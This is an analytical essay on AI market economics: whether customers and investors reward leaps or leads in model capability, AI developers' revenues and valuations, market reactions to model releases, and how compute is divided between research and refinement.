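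The usage totals also do not track individual customers. A new model could win users from a rival in the same week that the rival gained others, and the totals would hide both movements. A large application might also join OpenRouter around the time of a release and change the totals.

Total usage grew steadily through 2025, and most major releases had no visible effect on it. The clearest jump came in August, after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. This programming model was cheap and fast rather than a leap in capability, and at least one popular coding application offered it free.

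The evidence for leaps is stronger in data on how many businesses pay for AI at all. *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), from the expense-management company Ramp, reported that 45% of Ramp's American business customers paid for AI products in November 2025, unchanged from October. Ramp noted that adoption had climbed quickly earlier in the year, alongside a step change in what models could do, and thought the effect had faded. The share passed 50% in April 2026. Large advances may persuade new customers to try AI, and smaller ones may keep existing customers from leaving, but Ramp's only evidence for its explanation is the timing.

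### What customers pay for capability

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Each additional point went with a price about 3.9% higher:

price ratio = e^(0.039 × difference in points)

By this formula, a model that scores ten points more than another costs about 48% more. The premium is the same whether the developer gained the ten points in one release or in ten. The score alone accounts for only a tenth of the variation in prices (on a logarithmic scale). Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score.

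The price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Matching GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper in two years, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) also reports a thousandfold fall. Yet the average price customers paid per token changed little during 2025, because they used most of the savings to move to better models. A company whose model stops improving therefore can't expect to keep charging the same price for it.

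Many customers don't need the best model. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 51 out of 100, and those they used for translation averaged 32, while the best available model scored over 70. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these delivered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

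Frontier models can bring in most of the revenue even when they handle a small share of tokens. Suppose 16 of every 100 tokens come from models priced like Fable 5 and the other 84 cost 2.5% as much. The frontier models then account for 16 / (16 + 84 × 0.025), or 88%, of spending. Real prices vary more than this, but even if the frontier models cost only half as much as Fable 5 on average, they would still account for 79%.

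Lower prices alone bring in little extra revenue, at least at first. Several companies often host the same open model, which let Demirer and colleagues compare prices while holding quality almost constant. A 10% lower price went with about 12% more usage, so the host's revenue was only about 1% higher. Some of the extra usage came from OpenRouter's software, which can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demand for AI as a whole should respond even less in the short run, because a host that cuts its price mostly takes business from other hosts. Over several years, cheaper models may make new uses worthwhile.

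Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found in July 2026 that cheap Chinese models appealed to many businesses for particular tasks, but their appeal had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Do the customers stay?

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, argue that being first to solve a customer's problem brings a lasting reward. Their study of usage on OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), groups users by the month they started using a model and tracks how many keep using it. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. Users who started later left much faster.

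The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect. Customers try each new model on a job that no earlier one could do, and when one succeeds, they build their software around it and stop looking. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had such a loyal group, although customers adopted Gemini 2.0 Flash rapidly.

The pattern has other explanations. People who try a model in its first weeks may be more committed users in general, and those who arrive later have less time before something better comes out. Even if the original explanation is right, it describes a reward for crossing a threshold, which doesn't require a leap. If a job needs 95% reliability, the customer will choose a model that improves from 94% to 95% over one that leaps from 60% to 90%.

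Customers also keep using old models, more for practical reasons than out of loyalty. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B still in use after newer Qwen models had appeared. A company that has already adjusted its instructions, tested the results and controlled its costs may see little reason to start again, although the study warns that a snapshot of usage can't prove this. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes as surprising the number of users who stay with older models on a platform where switching is easy, and suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it appears.

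Such habits can change within months. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's share of open-model usage on hosting platforms fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the release of Llama 4. Two DeepSeek models reached a 75.6% share in June 2025 but fell to 31.1% by January 2026.

Businesses increasingly pay more than one AI supplier. In early 2026, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. They may want different models for different teams, or they may be trying both before choosing one. On Azure in 2025, most companies that used several models still gave over 90% of their work to one of them.

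### Anthropic's revenue and its models

Anthropic's preparations to go public have produced unusually good revenue data for 2026. The Financial Express reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter, $16.96 billion for the third and $33.24 billion for the nine months to September, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Growth rates in the same filing imply about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

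| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Notable Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | – | Opus 4.5, released in November |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% | Opus 4.6, released in early February |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 145% | Mythos Preview, announced in April |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on sale by mid-July |

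Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer.

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most dramatic advance of the year, but it probably explains little of the second-quarter growth, because the company first gave it to partners looking for flaws in software. Most customers were using Opus models. They may have taken months to make full use of Opus 4.6, released in February, since usage grows as companies connect a model to their systems and reorganise work around it.

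Much of the growth came from customers that Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Products may have contributed too, since by the third quarter over half of these larger customers used both Anthropic's applications and its service for developers, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But a customer who finds the model useful will probably buy more of everything, so this doesn't show whether the products caused the growth.

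The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed slower growth in the third quarter mainly on Anthropic's models getting worse in practice relative to their rivals. In his account, users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's data retention terms were a problem for some customers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5.

The benchmarks only partly support this. Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last month of the quarter, and Epoch AI still scored Claude Fable 5.1 above Astra in software engineering. But a customer who couldn't accept Fable's terms had to choose between an Opus model and a competitor. Relative quality in Mowshowitz's sense therefore depends on contracts and users' tastes as well as capability.

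Price is another possible explanation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. Running the Artificial Analysis index cost about $5,630 with Fable 5 and $3,440 with Sol. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* had warned in May that Codex, OpenAI's coding product, did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost almost nothing.

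A shortage of computing power can also hold back sales, however good the model. When demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot AI's capacity in July 2026, the company had to pause new subscriptions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* listed limited compute among the threats to Anthropic in May. But if a shortage had been the main problem in the third quarter, Anthropic's machines would have been fully used and its profit margin should have held up. Instead, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. This is weak evidence against a shortage, because spending on research or staff could have caused the loss.

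The newsletter Understanding AI raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. Some observers think people use less AI in the summer.

OpenAI's revenue helps a little in choosing between these explanations. It was running at about $24 billion a year in March 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December, it had reached about $50 billion a year by the end of November but had hardly changed in the previous two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If the report is right, growth stalled just after Astra took first place on the ECI, which is hard to reconcile with a large and immediate reward for having the best model.

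The stall could mean that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 won customers back for Anthropic, which is Mowshowitz's explanation, or that demand was weakening for everyone. Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue should show which is more likely. His explanation would be more likely if Anthropic grew faster while OpenAI stayed flat, and weakening demand would be more likely if both companies slowed. The comparison will be rough, because the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently.

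### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In some of these changes, the leading company may have stayed ahead by replacing its own model. Others probably involved gains too small for customers to notice.

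All else equal, a shorter lead reduces the return on a breakthrough. If a model brings in an extra $10 million a week while it leads, it earns an extra $520 million from a one-year lead and $70 million from a seven-week lead.

But the market has grown so much that a short lead may now be worth more than a long one used to be. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $88 million a week in 2025 and $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If being ahead raises sales by a tenth, a lead lasting all of 2025 would have added about $460 million in revenue, and a seven-week lead in the summer of 2026 about $910 million. However, Anthropic also spent $14.4 billion more on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, so the return on each dollar could still have fallen.

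A larger advance should also keep its developer ahead for longer. If rivals keep improving at the recent rate of about 16 ECI points a year, they need about six and a half weeks to close a two-point gap and seven and a half months to close a ten-point gap. A ten-point lead would therefore be worth five times as much as a two-point lead, even if customers paid nothing extra for its size. A leap is then worth attempting if it costs less than five times as much as the smaller advance, after allowing for its greater chance of failure. Rivals that can copy the method will close the gap sooner.

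By the same arithmetic, a company that stops improving its models falls behind. If each leader lasts seven weeks, the top position changes hands three or four times in six months, while the price of matching an older model's performance keeps falling. A company may therefore need regular small improvements to keep its revenue, even if they add little to it.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and the stock market

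The best-known market reaction to an AI model followed the January 2025 release of R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while o1-preview cost $15, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also reported training costs far below the usual estimates for frontier models, although later analyses questioned its figures.

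*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the R1 episode with the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot AI priced it as a frontier model.

| Change in share price or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
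| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

Companies that sell computing equipment had the heaviest losses in January 2025. Investors seem to have concluded that developers would need fewer chips if reasoning models were so cheap to build and run. Demand for AI chips did not fall over the next eighteen months. DeepSeek's R1 arrived only about six weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1, and was new mainly in its low cost. One of the largest market reactions so far therefore followed a model that was largely a refinement of OpenAI's breakthrough.

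K3 hurt its closest competitors most. Zhipu, which had previously offered the highest-scoring open model, lost about a third of its market value in two days. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models but have large businesses in other areas, and their shares fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%. A model could cause heavy losses by displacing the leader in one part of the market, even if it did not beat every frontier model.

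Taboga warns against treating these price changes as effects of the models. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran intensified. The figures also include market-wide movements, but a general market fall can't explain why Nvidia's shares fell most in one case and Zhipu's in the other.

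### What bond prices add

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for broader effects in US government bond yields. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Andrews and Farboodi classified each release using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. If the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted that release as a sign of faster progress than expected. They classed 17 releases as signs of faster progress and 13 as signs of slower progress.

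Long-term yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around the 17 faster releases and usually began 10 to 15 trading days beforehand, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models. Bigger changes in the forecast tended to go with bigger changes in yields over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but the link was not statistically significant over a longer window.

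This comes closest to showing that markets respond to the size of a surprise, but it doesn't show that they reward the developer, which earns nothing when government borrowing becomes cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around either kind of release. Investors may have expected most of the progress, or one company's gain may have offset another's loss.

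The fall in yields is puzzling. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or fear that it will kill everyone, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors became less convinced of either outcome, but there are other explanations. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save heavily and want safe assets. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (thetwocents) describes an estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt.

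*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors may therefore be reacting to who will benefit from AI as well as to how fast it is improving.

### Valuations before and after a leap

OpenAI and Anthropic have no listed shares, but their funding rounds show what private investors will pay. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects the valuations alongside each company's annualised revenue, its current pace of sales extended over a year.

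| Funding round | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | up to 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | about $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | up to 21 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between its two funding rounds of 2026. Between those rounds, its valuation grew 2.5-fold and its revenue grew at least 3.4-fold. If investors had paid a large premium for the leap, the valuation might have grown faster than the revenue. But the ratio of valuation to revenue often falls as a company grows, because the company has less room left to expand, and it might have fallen further without Mythos Preview.

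Investors also seem to be paying for a position that lasts much longer than seven weeks. Peterson calculated what the companies would have to earn to justify these valuations. With a 15% discount rate and cash margins that eventually reach 25%, OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $1.3 trillion after ten years and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the figures drop to $347 billion and $386 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash earned after the tenth year. Some of that cash might come from new drugs, materials or robots rather than from selling access to models, though outsiders can't tell how much investors are counting on this.

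More recent sales news has affected how some investors value Anthropic. After the company gave investors details of its finances in the autumn of 2026, some lowered their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. They did so within weeks of its weakest growth of the year, though its very large spending commitments may also have worried them.

Investments in laboratories without products show more clearly that investors will pay for a possible breakthrough. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superintelligent system without selling lesser products along the way. Investors valued it at about $5 billion that September and $32 billion in April 2025. The company had no revenue, but the second valuation was about a tenth of OpenAI's at the time.

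Investors don't need much confidence to pay such a price. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 3.2% chance of success justifies paying $32 billion, ignoring any delay. No customer would pay in advance for a model with those odds of existing. Investors may also have been paying for Sutskever's reputation, or for the chance that a larger company would buy the team.

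### Telling a leap from a lead

A company that makes a leap often takes the lead as well, so a rise in its revenue or valuation could be a reward for either. Separating them requires a comparison of many releases in which the two don't coincide. A simple version would be:

change in revenue = a × F + b × M + c × J

F is 1 if the model takes first place and 0 otherwise, M is its margin over the best rival, and J is its distance above the trend. Their coefficients are a, b and c. If only a is positive, customers pay more for the leading model, however small its lead. A positive b means they pay more for a bigger lead. A positive c means they pay more for a leap, even when the company that made it is still behind. The same test would work for valuations if the analyst knew what investors had expected beforehand.

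GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI while slightly below the trend, so any reward it earned was for leading. Kimi K3, by contrast, brought its developer close to the frontier without taking the lead, which makes it a useful comparison. But prices, contracts and computing capacity also differ between releases, and there are too few quarters of revenue data to account for all of them. Records of individual customers' spending would be much better because they could show, for example, whether customers who switch to a model that leads by ten points stay longer or spend more than those who switch to one that leads by one point.

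Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, tied on the Artificial Analysis index, but Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch AI's own work. If Fable 5.2 outsells Astra at a similar cost per task, customers are probably paying for an advantage that the index doesn't measure.

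## How do AI companies divide spending between new models and refinement?

AI companies choose what to work on long before customers or investors can reward the results, so their budgets give some idea of where they expect rewards. Compute is usually the largest item in those budgets. At the three companies with usable figures, the final training runs of released models used only a small part of the R&D compute budget. It is much harder to tell how much of the rest went toward searching for new methods.

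### OpenAI's compute in 2024

OpenAI spent almost $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of it paid for R&D and about $2 billion for inference. Only about $0.5 billion of the R&D money went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual cost $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion, and final training runs would account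 for about 7% of it instead of 10%.

OpenAI didn't publish the costs of its training runs, so Epoch AI estimated them. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that it took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $346 million, about 70% of all the spending on final runs.

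For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into money. Denain and Wu give a formula for this:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. If training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $45 million.

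The reasoning models were cheaper still. Epoch AI assumed that turning a base model such as GPT-4o into a reasoning model took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If the base model cost $45 million, the reasoning training cost between $0.5 million and $13 million. Reasoning was OpenAI's breakthrough of the year, yet most of the money for final runs probably went on GPT-4.5, a bigger model built with familiar methods. The cost of a final run is therefore a poor guide to how original the model is. The experiments that led to o1 may have cost far more, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate that spending from the rest of the $4.5 billion.

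### Two smaller companies

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released over twelve months starting three months later, to allow for the delay between training and release. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

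MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final training runs from the calculation but not the experiments behind them.

Final training runs also account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Chips sit idle during researchers' experiments when jobs fail, wait or need debugging, whereas engineers plan a final run to keep every chip busy. If final runs took 10% of spending but used chips twice as efficiently as everything else, they would still perform only about 18% of the operations.

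Denain and Wu also used the figures to test whether followers can copy the leaders' discoveries and so run fewer experiments. If they can, they should use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Followers may still need many experiments to work out details that the leaders keep secret, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

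The balance between research and inference varies even more. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, so R&D took 79% of its compute spending. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year, an R&D share of 95%. These high shares mostly reflect how little the companies were selling. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million, and a company with few customers will have a high research share whatever kind of research it does.

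### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It gives total spending on compute and infrastructure, along with the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the rest.

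| Spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Estimated |

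Subtracting the other two uses from the total gives the estimate for training, research and internal use. It is a minimum because the estimate for free access is a maximum and some of the cost of revenue may not be for compute. On these figures, the share going to research and internal use rose from about 52% to at least 66%.

Refinement may explain some of that rise in the research share. Anthropic spent 88 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. At the old rate, serving customers in early 2026 would have cost about $14 billion, more than the company's whole compute bill. More efficient models and higher revenue per unit of computing power both left more chips for research. The research share can therefore rise because existing products become cheaper to run, without any decision to take more risks.

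Even so, Anthropic chose to put a great deal into research. It runs its chips as a single pool, and it told investors that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. At least some of the chips it kept for training or experiments could therefore have served paying customers instead. This suggests that Anthropic expected more from future models than from some of the sales it could have made immediately.

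Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the pool, and the largest category is harder to interpret because it includes "internal use". Employees running Claude for their own work could be designing a new training method, fixing an application or writing a report. The share may grow if Anthropic carries out its plan to automate AI research, which TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the core of its business strategy.

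An amended filing in November added the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses over nine months. More than half of that compute spending, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for its donation programme. Paying extra for short-term capacity is a sign of shortage, which makes it more plausible that limited compute slowed growth over the summer.

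Earlier leaks about Anthropic's spending were fairly accurate. Before the prospectus, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus put total compute spending at $7.3 billion.

### OpenAI since 2024

R&D fell from almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Press projections still had the company's R&D compute spending rising from $5 billion to about $9 billion over the same period. R&D's share fell despite this increase partly because OpenAI also had to serve around a billion users.

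The reporter Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs, about $17 billion, were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI's compute budget that year, although the payments may not all have been for compute. These totals don't show how much OpenAI spent on research.

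Forecasts for later years are larger but no more detailed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reports an internal projection of about $235 billion through 2028. Both figures combine research with serving customers. If OpenAI split its 2026 commitment evenly, as in 2025, R&D would receive about $25 billion, but R&D's share of the budget had changed a lot in the previous year and could easily change again.

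Such forecasts can also be badly wrong within six months, because compute spending is growing so quickly. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites an April forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, that left about $15 billion for Anthropic, which had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

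### What counts as research?

None of these figures measures how much a company spends on seeking breakthroughs. Companies use R&D compute to test entirely new methods, but also to build larger versions of existing models, to fine-tune finished models (adapt them with further training) and to work on products. A company could devote two thirds of its compute to R&D and use nearly all of that share for refinement.

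A more useful set of accounts would divide the spending by purpose.

| Purpose | What it includes | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Tests of ideas that no released model uses | Some part of OpenAI's $4.5 billion outside final runs in 2024 |
| Larger models | Known methods at greater scale, with the trial runs that prepare for them | GPT-4.5 probably took most of OpenAI's final-run spending; the cost of the trial runs is unknown |
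| Refinement | Fine-tuning, cheaper versions, work on speed and reliability | Updates to GPT-4o took somewhere between 1% and 100% of its original compute |
| Products and internal use | Building applications, employees' own use of models | Some part of Anthropic's $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Serving customers | Inference for paying and free users | Up to $3.0 billion at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 |

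The best-known category of spending involves the least research. For new methods, the published figures are consistent with almost any share. Anthropic's $5.9 billion for research was 66% of its total compute spending. Testing new methods took less than 7% of the total if the company used a tenth of that money for it, and 33% if it used half.

Companies could narrow this range by labelling each experiment when they approve it, because people tend to reclassify ideas once they know the results. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was an uncertain new method before o1, but by the middle of 2025 doing more of it was an obvious way to improve a model. Someone labelling the early experiments in 2026 might count them as preparation for a product and forget similar ones that failed.

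Accountants would still need a rule for dividing shared costs between new models and refinement. A company can train one base model and release several products built on it, or use a large model to generate training data for a small one. A single experiment may also test a new idea and help settle the design of the next release.

Compute is only part of the cost of finding new ideas. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on R&D compute. A few researchers running small experiments may produce most of a company's original ideas while using very little of its compute, whereas scaling up a proven idea takes an enormous number of chips. Even perfect records of compute would therefore tend to understate the effort that goes into new methods.

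### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a rare case in which outsiders have some evidence about why a company chose one kind of work over another. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely broke the pattern by using less training compute than GPT-4.5.

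Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, with their estimated tenfold gain, then made it worthwhile to use far more for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training, which reduces the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

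OpenAI could in principle have combined GPT-4.5's larger scale with the new post-training methods. But in reinforcement learning the model has to attempt a very large number of tasks, and each attempt costs more and takes longer with a larger model. Researchers also have to design the tasks and run experiments to find which settings work. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, because doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have needed more time, data or experimental compute than it had.

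OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been better at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue, and because people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build one. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it).

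This is Epoch AI's reconstruction from costs and dates, not OpenAI's account of its decision. If it is right, market pressure led OpenAI to put off the larger project and take the quicker gain. Competition seems to have favoured the new method, a breakthrough less than a year old, because it produced results sooner than another increase in scale would have. This isn't, then, a simple case of a company preferring refinement to new ideas.

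OpenAI did not necessarily spend less on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, although the final training run alone would suggest that it did. The company's projected R&D compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably cost more in total than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it within eight months. After that, a company could keep up the pace only by increasing its whole training budget just as fast, so Epoch AI expected bigger pre-training runs to become attractive again. It also warned that a lack of good training data or suitable tasks might prevent this.

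OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it doesn't publish the training compute of its models, so it's uncertain whether GPT-6 reversed the decline. OpenAI certainly had enough chips to do so. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. The cluster that trained GPT-4.5 would have been between 10% and 26% of the 2024 total, but only 2% to 6% of the 2025 total. A run of the same size in 2026 would therefore have diverted a far smaller share of OpenAI's chips from experiments and serving customers.

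### Moving staff and chips to ChatGPT

In early December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier to strong reviews. Altman asked staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at personalising its answers. OpenAI delayed other projects, including advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

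The memo is direct evidence that a competitor's release can push a company towards refinement. But the delayed projects were mostly new products, so the code red is stronger evidence that OpenAI favoured its main product over other products than that it favoured it over research. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days after the memo, far too soon to have developed a model from scratch, so the code red can have influenced at most the final stages of its development.

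Citing current and former employees, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that several senior staff had left partly because of the change. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment.

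Both accounts could be partly true, because the budget was growing so fast. Suppose long-term research received 80% of a $5 billion R&D budget in one year and 55% of a $9 billion budget in the next. Its funding would have risen from $4 billion to about $5 billion, and it would still have had the majority. But funding for ChatGPT's models would have quadrupled from $1 billion to about $4 billion, and researchers whose projects lost chips would have had good reason to complain. The percentages also depend on what OpenAI counts as long-term research, since a method that might improve ChatGPT in two years could be classified either way.

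### Frequent releases and lower prices

Much of the work that customers see is refinement. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Typical work cost about 25% less with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Anthropic attributed both savings to lower prices and greater efficiency, and said it had preserved its profit margins. Fable 5.1 has the same basic price per token as Fable 5, so much of its saving presumably came from using fewer tokens per task.

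Opus 5.5 came with a price cut, but TheZvi also considered it clearly the best model available at the time. The same development work can make a model both cheaper and more capable, so accounts that separate cost-cutting from capability would have to split some projects between the two.

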